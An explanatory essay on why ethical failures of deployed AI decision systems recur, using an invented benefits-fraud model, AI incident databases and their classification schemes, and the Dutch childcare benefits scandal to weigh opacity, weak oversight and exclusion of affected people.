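# Why ethical failures in deployed AI systems recur: opacity, weak oversight and the exclusion of affected people

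## What an ethical failure of a deployed AI system is

Public agencies and companies use AI systems to decide who receives a benefit, which families a social worker investigates, whom a court releases before trial and which patients get extra care. More recently, they have also begun using chatbots to answer questions and give advice. Some of these systems have seriously harmed people, and in surprisingly similar ways. Someone is falsely accused, or is refused something and nobody will explain why, and the mistake takes months or years to correct. Why do such similar harms recur when different people built the systems for different purposes, using methods that range from basic arithmetic to elaborate machine learning?

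Engineers have asked much the same question about oil rigs and aircraft. Aloisio and Marais (2020), in *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, compared 30 accidents with 33 failed engineering projects and found 23 kinds of cause, most of which appeared in both groups. Organisations may fail in a limited number of ways, whatever they make, but some of the similarity came from the method. They reworded each finding to remove specific details, so that a drilling crew became "personnel", and this made the cases look more alike. The same caution applies to AI, because "nobody checked" describes many disasters but explains one only if somebody can say who should have checked what, and when.

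### Harm, wrong and breakdown

An ethical failure occurs when an AI system in use harms or wrongs people, for example by discriminating against them or by leading officials to accuse them falsely or deny them a right. It counts as an ethical failure even if the software ran as its designers intended.

An invented case shows why. A city benefits office pays income support to 50,000 people and buys a model to find fraud among them. The model gives each recipient a risk score, an estimate of how likely some outcome is. The office refers the people with the highest scores to investigators, who suspend payment while they look. The developer trained the model to predict overpayments, because the office had years of records of them. Most overpayments happen when someone's wages change and the payslip arrives late, so people who work irregular shifts get high scores. One of them, a hospital cleaner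 who has declared every hour she worked, loses six weeks' money and falls behind on her rent. The software has no bug, and the model predicts overpayments about as well as the developer promised.

The company that built the model is its developer, and the benefits office is the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use on people. One body can be both under the EU's AI Act, whose definitions are on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. An office that commissions a model and runs it under its own name counts as the deployer and also as the "provider", the Act's word for a developer. The cleaner, who never touches the software, is one of the affected people, the people a system makes decisions about or who feel its effects. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe an imbalance in which officials choose what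 to do with a prediction, while the people it concerns "can only respond, appeal, or contest".

Her rent arrears are a harm, but the idea of a wrong is broader. Even if the investigator had cleared her within a day, at no cost to her, the office would still have wronged her by treating her as a suspect because of her shifts. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) names coercion, deception and domination among the moral failures that AI systems can involve, and a person can suffer any of these without a measurable loss.

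An ethical failure is different from a malfunction, in which the software breaks. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes its definition of failure from an engineering standard, which includes a system's "inability to perform within specified limits". By that definition, the benefits model has not failed. If the scoring server crashed overnight and clerks worked from last week's list, the office would have a malfunction but perhaps no ethical failure. A bug that added a zero to people's wages could easily produce both. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) traces harm both to systems that malfunction and to designers who never properly worked out how a system's function would benefit anyone.

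The line between an ethical failure and a product that doesn't work is not always clear. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticizes scholars and policymakers for debating the ethics of AI products without asking whether the products work, but concedes that "work" is hard to define. Fitness for the intended use is an incomplete test, since some intended uses are impossible. A product can meet its vendor's specification and still not solve the buyer's problem. And if a product works only when it satisfies everyone with a stake in it, "working" covers most of ethics. An office that paid for a fraud detector and got a late-payslip detector might fairly call it broken. Defining ethical failure by what happens to people avoids having to decide what counts as working.

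Finally, misuse means that an outsider uses a system to cause harm, as a blackmailer would after stealing the office's list of suspects. The AI Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is broader and covers any predictable use outside the intended purpose. An investigator who treats a score meant for sorting files as proof of guilt misuses the system in that sense. But she works for the office, which is responsible for what she does, so the result is an ethical failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which covers general-purpose AI such as chatbots, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from wide use across society. The cleaner's case fits none of these categories well, because nobody attacked the system, it didn't malfunction, and the harm came from its use in a single office.

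### Where a failure can enter

Suresh and Guttag (2019) thought "biased data", a common explanation for this sort of outcome, was too vague to help anyone fix the problem. Their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, separates six sources of harm between data collection and the use of the finished model, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists nine. A benefits decision also includes setting a purpose before any data is collected and handling an appeal after the model has been used.

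The office exists to recover money from cheats. It could have used the same records to find people entitled to support they have never claimed. Liu and colleagues observe that a predictive system can put a cost-cutting policy into practice and lend it legitimacy. In that case, the problem exists before anyone writes code.

The developer then chooses what to predict. The office has no direct record of fraud, so the developer uses overpayment as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists a real tool that predicts foster placement or repeated referrals as a proxy for child maltreatment. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, ordinary testing shows whether a model predicts the proxy, but not whether the proxy measures what matters. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified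 Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, want that question to be central to any decision about whether to build a tool.

A bad proxy is also easy to confuse with a bad goal. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a book on fairness in machine learning, discusses a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs. Its developers may have mistaken cost for need, or the health system may have wanted to spend less, in which case cost was a suitable measure.

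The training data come from past investigations. If investigators spent ten years visiting homes mainly in two districts, the records will show many overpayments there and few elsewhere. Whether collecting more data helps depends on what is wrong with the data. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles and who fixes it by adding more pictures of women. Her colleague tries the same fix on a hiring model, but it fails because his data consist of human ratings, and more ratings of the same sort teach the model the same thing. More records from the same kind of investigation would likewise not fix the benefits office's model.

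A developer can introduce error at the modelling stage by fitting one formula to groups that differ. For example, a sudden drop in income may be a warning sign for a salaried clerk but normal for a cleaner who works shifts.

Next comes the threshold, the score above which the office acts. Suppose, generously, that the score did track fraud, so that the office flagged 80 percent of the cheats and only 10 percent of everyone else. The result still depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing to be predicted is in the population. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of cheats whom the model flags and *f* the share of honest people whom it flags, then the share of flagged people who really are cheats is

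*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With a base rate of 2 percent, the office flags 800 cheats and 4,900 honest people. The 4,900 are false positives, people the system wrongly flags, and they make up 86 percent of the list. If a fifth of recipients were cheating, two thirds of the people the same model flagged would be cheats. A stricter threshold might flag 500 cheats and 980 honest people, which would greatly reduce the false positives but miss half the cheats. Someone has to choose how to balance these errors, and moving the model to a place with a different base rate can upset that balance even if the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues mention a pretrial tool whose thresholds led to excessive detention in places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the training data.

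An investigator now opens the cleaner's file and sees the score at the top. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, and an investigator with forty files to close by Friday could easily do this. People also make the opposite mistake of disregarding the machine. Liu and colleagues cite a pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool's suggestions about which employment programme to offer.

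The office notifies the cleaner that it has suspended her payment pending review. The notice omits the score and the overpayment record behind it, so she cannot know that she needs to explain a late payslip from last spring. When she appeals, the online form has a box for her income but none for the date her employer reported it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a similar real case, in which a care assessor recorded no foot problems for an amputee. A clerk with some discretion would have seen the absurdity. In 2025 the OMB, the White House budget office, told US federal agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for AI that significantly affects the public. According to the National Law Review, these include remedies or appeals for affected individuals.

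Not every system has all these stages in this form. A system built by turning written rules into code may have no training data, but its programmers can still mistranslate a rule or settle an ambiguity that a legislature left open. For chatbots, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, describes how weak age checks, a persuasive interface and the lack of a crisis procedure can combine to produce one severe outcome.

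### Who could catch the error

An AI system is opaque when outsiders cannot find out that it is in use, how it reaches its results or how often it is wrong. According to *Responsible AI* (2026), users then cannot verify a decision, affected people cannot contest it and auditors cannot assess whether it complies with the rules. The remedy is disclosure, which can be partial. For example, a city may list its fraud model in a public register without publishing error rates, and people cannot learn from the register whether the model selected them.

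Oversight is checking by someone with the information, authority and duty to correct or stop a system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets similar but stricter requirements. The overseer must have the power to avert a risk, know when and how to act, be able to carry the action through, and want to do so. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight happens at several levels. One person corrects single outputs as they appear, another watches the pattern over weeks and retrains or redesigns the system, and a compliance officer enforces the law. The paper also warns against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. An investigator who can overrule a score but never learns how often the scores are wrong is close to that position.

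Participation means that affected people have a part in deciding whether and how a deployer uses a system, which can range from being consulted to holding a veto. The cleaner's appeal is not participation, because it concerns her own case and does not change the model.

The table applies these ideas to the benefits office.

| Stage | What disclosure could reveal | Who could check | What recipients could contribute |
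|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The office seeks fraud, not unclaimed benefits | City council, or a court | Whether they accept the aim |
| What to predict | "Fraud" means past overpayment | Auditor free to question the proxy | Late payslips cause overpayments |
| Training data | Which districts and years the records cover | Developer, outside auditor | Mistakes in their own records |
| Model | Error rates for each group | Developer, outside auditor | Which groups to compare |
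| Threshold | How many flagged people prove innocent | Office managers, regulator | How many false accusations are tolerable |
| Human decision | How often investigators overrule the score | Senior caseworker | What an investigator tends to miss |
| Notice | The reason for the suspension | Compliance officer, regulator | Whether anyone understands the letter |
| Appeal | How many appeals succeed | Tribunal or court | What evidence people can really obtain |

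Anyone who has lived on shift wages could have told the office about late payslips before it signed the contract. A tribunal might learn about them only two years later, from individual appeals, and an auditor hired only to check the model's accuracy might never mention them.

### What starts a harm and what lets it continue

A starting cause puts an error into a system, and a sustaining condition lets that error reach people and keep reaching them. In the benefits case, the harm starts with the choice of overpayment as the proxy. It continues partly because the letter is uninformative and no one at the office counts successful appeals. Changing the letter would not have helped the first person the office wrongly suspended, but it might have prevented wrongful suspensions hundreds of cases later.

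Missing checks before launch are hard to classify. A competent reviewer could have protected even the first person harmed, but the lack of review only let through somebody else's mistake in choosing the proxy, so it belongs with the sustaining conditions. Some conditions, such as secrecy, can both start and prolong the harm. A manager who expects that no outsider will ever examine the system may choose a proxy carelessly for that reason.

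*How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* explains a related distinction in James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. Reason divides the holes into active failures, which are slips and violations by frontline workers, and latent failures, such as poor management decisions and flawed design. These categories depend on where in the organisation a cause arises, so a bad proxy counts as a latent failure even though it starts the harm. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the assumptions in an accident model shape what an analysis finds. For example, an investigator trained to look for frontline error will tend to attribute the harm to a caseworker's carelessness.

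Telling the two kinds of cause apart also requires records that many offices may not keep. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) calls for deployers to preserve records of design changes, approvals and oversight arrangements along with technical logs, so that an investigator can see whether a management decision contributed. It adds that some diffuse harms are discovered only when affected people report them.

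Five explanations of why such failures recur differ over which kind of cause matters most:

- Failures last because people outside the organisation cannot see that a system is in use, how it works or how often it errs.
- Failures last because nobody with the information, authority and duty to correct the system does so, a gap that software can widen by making a decision seem to come from no one.
- Failures begin when developers and deployers shut affected people out of the early choices, as *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues of a child-welfare tool whose official documents record no trace of families' concerns as an input to its design.
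- Failures begin when someone sets a system a task that no system can do, as Raji and colleagues hold of attempts to read criminality from a face.
- Failures begin with the organisation's own aims, such as cutting costs, which the system then carries out faithfully.

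## How failures are recorded and classified, and what the records can show

Researchers can study why ethical failures recur by collecting a few hundred of them and counting their causes. They can draw on several public collections of AI incidents, events in which someone reports that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The counts depend heavily on who collected the incidents and which causes the people classifying them could choose from.

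### Three collections

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Its incident numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026, up from the 874 incidents that *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) analysed in January 2025. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Anyone can submit a report, but a few contributors account for most of the incidents. The database's *About* page credits one editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, roughly half of the total. "Anonymous" is next, with 156.

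The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (*AIM*), run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, draws its entries automatically from news articles. AI writes the summaries and explains the labels. The monitor held about 17,000 entries in September 2026. Under the OECD's definition, an incident must have led, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The monitor also lists hazards, where harm is plausible but hasn't happened. Of the 17 newest entries at one point in mid-September, eight were hazards, including a warning from China's minister of state security and a pledge by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down AI development. Because the monitor includes hazards, it does not document nine times as much harm as the AI Incident Database, though it has about nine times as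 many entries.

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) takes submissions from the public. It defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) uses this repository rather than the other two because it was the largest crowdsourced collection and already contained most of their incidents. In September 2024 it had 622 reports of events from 2023 and 2024 alone.

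The AI Incident Database could take the case of the hospital cleaner from the invented benefits office, because she suffered a harm and an AI system was involved. The OECD's list doesn't mention lost income, so her case might have to qualify as a breach of her legal rights. It doesn't fit well with AIAAIC's definition, which requires something "sudden", because the fault has been suspending shift workers' payments for two years, but a volunteer might well add it anyway. The bigger obstacle is that she doesn't know an AI system was involved, because the office's letter didn't mention a score. She therefore has no reason to send her story to an incident database, and a reporter who hears it may take it for ordinary bureaucratic incompetence.

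Incidents also vary widely in how many people they affect. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 additions to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. In one, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. In another, police in Maryland allegedly arrested one woman wrongly because of a facial recognition lead. The database counts each as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that happens again is a new incident or part of the old one. This uncertainty makes it harder to use the records to study why failures recur.

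### Sorting by cause and sorting by harm

Suppose a local newspaper does find out about the score. It reports that the benefits office stopped a cleaner's payments for six weeks after a computer model flagged her, that other shift workers have similar complaints, and that the office is "reviewing its processes". A coder has to classify the case from the article. Some classification schemes sort incidents by cause and others by harm.

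The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme records causes by linking a system's purpose and technology to the technical reason it failed. The coder marks each label as "known" or "potential". Here, the goal is known to be fraud detection. The method is presumably a classifier, but newspapers seldom name the algorithm, so that label is only potential. The coder might also list distributional bias as a potential technical cause, on the theory that the training data over-represented certain people. An engineer building another fraud detector could use this record. But the scheme covers only technical causes, so the coder cannot record the uninformative letter or the decision to look for overpayments instead of unclaimed benefits.

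The causal taxonomy from MIT's AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, has three variables: entity, intent and timing. All three are hard to code in the cleaner's case. The entity is "AI" if the harm arose from the system's own decisions and "human" if it arose from a human decision, such as a poor choice of training data, and here both are true. Intent is "intentional" if the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal. Nobody at the office wanted to cut off honest people, but a manager who had seen that 86 percent of the flagged people would be innocent would have expected that result. A coder would record the timing as "post-deployment" because the harm happened in use, although the developer chose the bad proxy long before.

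The AI Incident Database gives totals for 988 incidents coded this way. Coders recorded AI as the entity in 699 (71 percent) and humans in 281 (28 percent). They marked 560 as unintentional and 416 as intentional, and they coded the timing of 958 (97 percent) as post-deployment. The timing variable records when the risk appears, which will nearly always be after deployment in a collection of harms from systems in use. The 97 percent figure therefore doesn't show that developers work carefully and deployers introduce the problems.

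The harm framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. Tangible harm must involve an observable injury, loss or damage. The cleaner's six weeks without money would count as a tangible financial loss that has occurred. If the investigator had cleared her within a day, the coder could have entered only an intangible harm, or nothing. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* builds on the CSET categories and has a language model rate every incident for 13 kinds of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The model rates each incident separately, so the taxonomy misses harms that build up across many events. One cleaner's rent arrears would presumably score near the bottom, even if the same thing had happened to many other cleaners the newspaper didn't find.

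MIT also has a domain taxonomy, whose seven domains and 24 subdomains give the coder too much choice. The coder could reasonably classify the case as unfair discrimination, unequal performance across groups, lack of capability, lack of transparency or governance failure. Judging by the published totals, each incident seems to get only one domain. If so, the record omits any others that apply.

The harm schemes are easier to apply, because a newspaper usually reports what happened to the victim, but they are less useful for prevention. Two offices could cause the same six weeks of hardship, one through a bad proxy and the other through a clerk's typing error, and CSET's categories would group them together. The cause schemes would separate them, but only if the coder knew details that the reporter probably didn't know. Sidhu and colleagues don't think the variety of schemes is a problem in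 itself, since people use them to answer different questions, but they note that no one has applied any of them to the whole AI Incident Database.

### Counting causes in 202 incidents

Early work on these collections mostly sorted incidents by topic. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), for example, classified 150 incidents from the AI Incident Database by ethical issue. It found a sharp increase after 2010, and most of the incidents were in the United States, China and the United Kingdom. Hadan and colleagues also coded the causes of incidents, who was responsible, who disclosed them and what happened next.

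The researchers started with AIAAIC's 622 reports from 2023 and 2024 and kept the 210 that the repository had labelled as privacy or ethical issues. They removed 11 duplicates, added six new reports and dropped three that described no verified harm, risk or public concern, which left 202. Two researchers read 33 of these line by line and drafted a set of codes. They then coded the rest independently in weekly batches of about 34, meeting after each batch to settle disagreements and revise the codes.

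The counts below are from the version posted in March 2025. The September revision, which Hadan and colleagues published in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*, has a new abstract but the same 202 incidents and the same emphasis on poor organisational decisions and legal non-compliance. The new abstract omits the earlier statement that "we urgently need" child-specific protections, and mentions child protection only as an area where the paper's guidance might help.

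| Type of cause | Incidents | Share of 202 | Most common code of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 117 | 58% | Lack of informed consent or transparency (81) |
| Human | 69 | 34% | Abuse of AI tools (54) |
| Technical | 25 | 12% | Misinterpretation, hallucination, malfunction or inefficiency (21) |
| Developer | 10 | 5% | Problematic functions built into the system (10) |
| Governmental | 8 | 4% | Legal loophole (5) |
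| No information | 15 | 7% | |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because an incident can have several causes.

The 58 percent figure is weak evidence that organisations, and not algorithms, are the problem, though that may be true. Most of the organisational total comes from the consent code, which coders applied to 25 of the 28 cases where a company reused people's data to train AI and 24 of the 32 where it reused data to run an AI feature. These cases are mostly complaints about companies taking photos, posts and recordings without asking. The next largest organisational codes, legal non-compliance (32 incidents) and poor business ethics (22), are closer to judgements of an organisation's conduct than to explanations of it.

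The largest type, with 78 incidents, is faked or non-consensual imagery and impersonation, and 48 of those trace back to people abusing the tools. Misuse such as a schoolboy making fake nudes of a classmate is terrible, but it has little to do with how a benefits office picks a proxy. Only a minority of the 202 incidents resemble the cleaner's case. In one, a shop accused a woman of theft after a false facial recognition match, even though she produced three forms of photo identification. In another, a child protection worker used AI to draft a custody report and didn't review it properly.

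The sample may also be unrepresentative of AIAAIC itself. Hadan and colleagues checked 20 random reports without the privacy or ethics labels and found that 12 met the study's definitions. If that rate held for all 412 unlabelled reports, the study left out about 250 relevant incidents, more than the 202 it analysed. Hadan and colleagues argue that reading more reports would not have produced new codes, because the 12 showed similar patterns and themes. This reasonably supports the list of causes but does little to support the percentages, which could change considerably if the sample doubled.

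The paper acknowledges that public reports "cannot fully untangle the internal decision-making processes" behind an incident. An organisational cause therefore means that a report described something an organisation did or failed to do. The reports usually don't show whether a manager overruled a warning or nobody gave one.

### What the collections of 2026 add

Newer material is larger in volume and covers more kinds of system, but much of it still concerns scams and fakes. Atherton sorts the 148 additions from May to July 2026 by theme. Scams and impersonation account for 27, political influence operations for 25, errors in court filings and other formal records for 19, and robots, self-driving cars and other physical systems for 18. A group of 11 covers cybersecurity and AI agents, which barely featured in the 2023–2024 reports. Only eight concern public-sector power, civil rights and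 automated decisions by institutions.

Atherton warns against treating such groups as frequencies. Fourteen of the 25 political entries come from Kosovo, where Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases after seeing reports of manipulated media around the country's election. The number reflects that search, and there is no reason to think Kosovo has more political deepfakes than its neighbours. A count of new entries can also include older events, such as the Maryland arrest, which happened in 2021 but entered the database in 2026.

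The 2025 study found that sanctions or corrections followed in 74 cases (37 percent), and that developers took corrective or protective measures short of a ban in only 20. Criticism and public backlash were more common, at 55 percent. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses in much finer detail, including incident investigation, compensation, content controls, court action, restrictions on market access, and denial. In a reliability test, two sets of codes for the same 300 items agreed closely on most categories. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.97 for interventions by courts and police, and a lower but still respectable 0.73 for changes to board structure and oversight. The difference suggests that coders find lawsuits easier to recognise than changes in oversight.

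### What the codebooks can record

If opacity, weak oversight or exclusion causes failures, it can appear in a count only if the classification has a code for it. The table shows where each might appear. The MIT figures are upper limits, calculated from the totals for the most common categories and assuming one domain per incident.

| Codebook | Opacity | Weak oversight | Exclusion of affected people |
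|---|---|---|---|
| Hadan and colleagues | Lack of informed consent or transparency: 81 of 202 | No single code; parts of four codes, 26 of 202 at most | None; bias is nearest, with 7 |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Lack of transparency or interpretability: 8 of 988 at most | Governance failure: 40 of 988 at most | None |
| MIT causal taxonomy | None | None | None |
| GMF | None; it covers technical causes | None | None |
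| CSET | None; it covers harms | None | None |

Opacity is a factor in 40 percent of incidents under one codebook and in less than one percent under another. The incidents differ, but I doubt that explains the whole gap.

Hadan and colleagues allowed several causes per incident, so a coder could record missing consent alongside any other cause. A coder who can assign only one domain label has to choose between transparency and the harm itself, and someone coding a wrongful arrest will naturally choose discrimination or a lack of capability. The consent and transparency codes also mean different things. If a company trains a model on holiday photos without asking, it has a consent problem, but we learn little from that about whether outsiders could find out how often the model errs.

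The 2025 codebook divides oversight problems among missing fail-safe measures, absent platform policies, legal loopholes and excessive trust in AI. MIT's governance failure category mostly concerns regulation that lags behind the technology, so it doesn't fit well when a senior caseworker at a benefits office never looks at overruled scores.

Of the three causes, exclusion is the one the codebook covers least well. The closest it comes is the definition of the bias code, which mentions "insufficient consideration of diverse perspectives during development". Hadan and colleagues also have a code for the public's lack of trust in AI, and they applied it to South Korea's plan for AI textbooks, which was delayed because more than 56,000 parents opposed it. They thus classified the parents' objection as a cause of the incident. Someone who thinks failures begin with exclusion would ask whether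 the ministry had consulted parents before it announced the plan, but the codebook has no code for the answer, so the count for exclusion is zero whether or not it had.

### Why counting failures cannot settle their causes

Better codes would help, but the collections have a deeper problem, which is that they contain only failures. Suppose that 80 percent of recorded failures involve opaque systems. To know whether opacity makes failure more likely, one also needs the share of all systems in use that are opaque. If *q* is the opaque share among failures and *Q* the opaque share among all systems, then the risk for an opaque system, relative to an open one, is

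[*q* / (1 − *q*)] ÷ [*Q* / (1 − *Q*)].

If 80 percent of failures involve opaque systems (*q*), the relative risk of failure depends on what share of all systems are opaque (*Q*). If *Q* is 50 percent, opaque systems are four times as likely to fail as open ones. If *Q* is 80 percent, both kinds are equally likely to fail, and if *Q* is 90 percent, opaque systems are less than half as likely to fail. Nobody knows *Q*, because nobody has a full list of the systems in use.

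Even *q* is uncertain, since it describes the failures that people reported. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count combines how widely people use a system, how often it does harm per use, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. If reports about benefits models double next year, agencies may have bought twice as many models, the models may have become worse, or press coverage may have improved. Opacity makes the counts especially hard to interpret, because it hides failures and perhaps also prolongs them. An office that publishes its error rates could easily generate more incident reports than one that publishes nothing.

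Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the number of harmful conversations described in those entries rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries covered large numbers of people. Three others were safety tests. The framework treats such figures as a lower limit on harm, estimates use separately, and does not classify a trend when the evidence is too thin, which seems right.

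The records reflect the biases of their sources. According to Mengesha and colleagues, collections built from news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and miss slow or diffuse ones. In the AIAAIC sample, victims and the general public disclosed more incidents than any other group, while developers and deployers each disclosed less than 5 percent. Victims can report that nobody told them anything, but they usually can't report that a reviewer signed off on the model without reading the test results. A count based on their accounts will therefore tend to include more cases of missing consent than of failed oversight, even if both are equally common.

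Coders also know the outcome when they assign causes. If an article says that an office launched a model without an outside review and that the model then seriously harmed people, a coder will naturally list the missing review as a cause. Other offices may have skipped the review without any trouble, and no one wrote about them. High agreement between coders doesn't solve this, because they all learned the outcome from the same article. Automated coding has the same problem. MIT reports that its language model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but MIT still calls the resulting patterns "indicative".

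The records still prove that a kind of failure can happen, and a well-documented case can rule out some explanations for that particular failure. If an email shows that a manager ignored an auditor's warning to the benefits office about late payslips, we can reject the explanation that the failure lasted because nobody inside the office could see the problem. One such case does not show how often managers ignore warnings.

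### Comparisons that would do better

The most useful comparison would be between similar systems with and without a given safeguard. Suppose two cities buy the same fraud model, but only one sends suspended recipients a letter saying which records led to the suspension. A researcher could count how many honest people each city suspends for every 1,000 people flagged, and how long each city takes to restore their payments. The data should come from the cities' case files, not press reports, because the city that sends the letters may get more press coverage if its residents know what to complain about, and so look worse. The length of the suspensions matters as much as the number, since the letters may work mainly by shortening them.

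The two cities would also differ in other ways. Comparing one city before and after it changes its letter removes many of those differences, but organisations often adopt safeguards after a scandal, when errors are unusually high and would probably have fallen anyway. Combining the two comparisons is better. Suppose suspensions of honest people lasting over a month fall from 200 to 120 per 1,000 flagged in the city with the new letter, and from 190 to 160 in the other. The first city's figure fell by 80, but 30 of that might have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 50. This assumes that the two cities would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which a few years of earlier figures could help to check.

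A single office could test letters better still by sending the new version to a random half of the people it suspends. Outside review is harder to assign at random within one office, but a regulator with too few auditors could choose at random which offices to audit first. Participation is the hardest to test because it is supposed to take effect before anyone has chosen the system's purpose or proxy, so there is no earlier version to compare with. Comparing offices that consult people voluntarily with those that don't could also mislead, because the offices that consult are probably more careful in other ways. A government that planned to require consultation everywhere could introduce it office by office in a random order, then compare what the early and late offices decided to build.

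## The view that failures last because no one outside can see them

Those who blame opacity start from the fact that nobody can run such a comparison on a system they have never heard of, and that the people it harms can't complain about it. They accept that large organisations make mistakes all the time, but they worry that a mistake nobody outside can see may continue for years.

### Forms of opacity

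Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, describes three forms of opacity. One is secrecy, where a company or agency hides its system to protect a product or stop people from gaming it. Another is a lack of technical literacy, since publishing code does little for people who can't read it. The third is the model's complexity. Even a skilled programmer with full access may not be able to tell how a model that combines hundreds of inputs arrived at a particular score.

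The law professor Frank Pasquale focuses on secrecy in *The Black Box Society* (2015). He argues that companies and governments learn more and more about people, while trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements stop people from learning how those organisations use the information. He is also suspicious of complexity, because an organisation can create it on purpose, for instance by answering a request for information with a huge number of documents.

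In a fourth form, the organisation itself doesn't know how often it errs. A benefits office that has never counted the honest people it suspends has no error rate for a leak or a court order to reveal. France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, scores millions of households for the risk that they have been overpaid. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained the code of earlier versions and found that low income and unemployment both raised a person's score. But when journalists investigated the model in 2023, the CNAF said it had never audited it for bias. Nobody had measured whether the errors fell more heavily on some groups than on others.

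### How an error comes to look like an isolated case

American law generally entitles someone who loses a government benefit to notice of the reasons and a chance to contest them. In *Technological Due Process*, Danielle Citron (2008) argues that automation weakens both. In Colorado, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. A hearing is of little use if neither the claimant nor the hearing officer can see which rule the computer applied, so Citron wants every system to keep an audit trail of the rules behind each decision.

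In the invented example of the benefits office, the hospital cleaner's letter didn't mention a score, so she may think that a clerk made a mistake or that a neighbour reported her. If she appeals and wins, the tribunal corrects her case, but the model keeps flagging other shift workers.

Each successful appeal also looks like a one-off. Suppose that 2 percent of the 4,900 honest people on the office's list appeal, and 20 judges hear the cases over two years. Each judge sees about five, or one every five months, among hundreds of other cases, and is unlikely to notice that they all involved late payslips. A letter giving the reason would have helped the cleaner, but only someone with the totals could see the pattern.

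### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

People who hold this view most often cite a case from the Netherlands, where the state refunds part of what parents pay for childcare. Between 2005 and 2019, the tax office, which pays this benefit, wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud and ordered them to repay their benefits in full, often tens of thousands of euros.

Pressure to find fraud increased in 2013, after journalists revealed that a gang had helped Bulgarian migrants claim Dutch allowances and leave the country. The government set up a special anti-fraud team, and the tax office began using a machine-learning model that scored applications for risk. Officials checked the high-scoring applications by hand but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), received no explanation for the scores.

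The Dutch data protection authority later found that the tax office had misused nationality data in three ways (*Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*). The office kept records of applicants' second nationalities that it didn't need, used nationality data to look for organised fraud, and used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator in the automatic risk system. It should have removed the dual-nationality records in 2014, but *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (NL Times, 2020) reported that the office still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018.

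Parents knew none of this when they learned that their payments had stopped and that they owed money. They received letters requesting more evidence without specifying which document was missing. When some parents later asked for their files, the tax office sent them page after page of blacked-out text.

The story came out slowly, starting in August 2017, when the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 parents who had used one childminding agency in Eindhoven and recommended compensation. The broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* took up the case in September 2018. In May 2019 they reported that the data protection authority was investigating claims of ethnic profiling, and members of parliament demanded answers, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019). The authority published its findings in July 2020.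 That December, a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

The authority then fined the tax office €2.75 million. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that in this case "unlawful processing with an algorithm has violated the right to non-discrimination" (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024), blamed government, parliament and the courts, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

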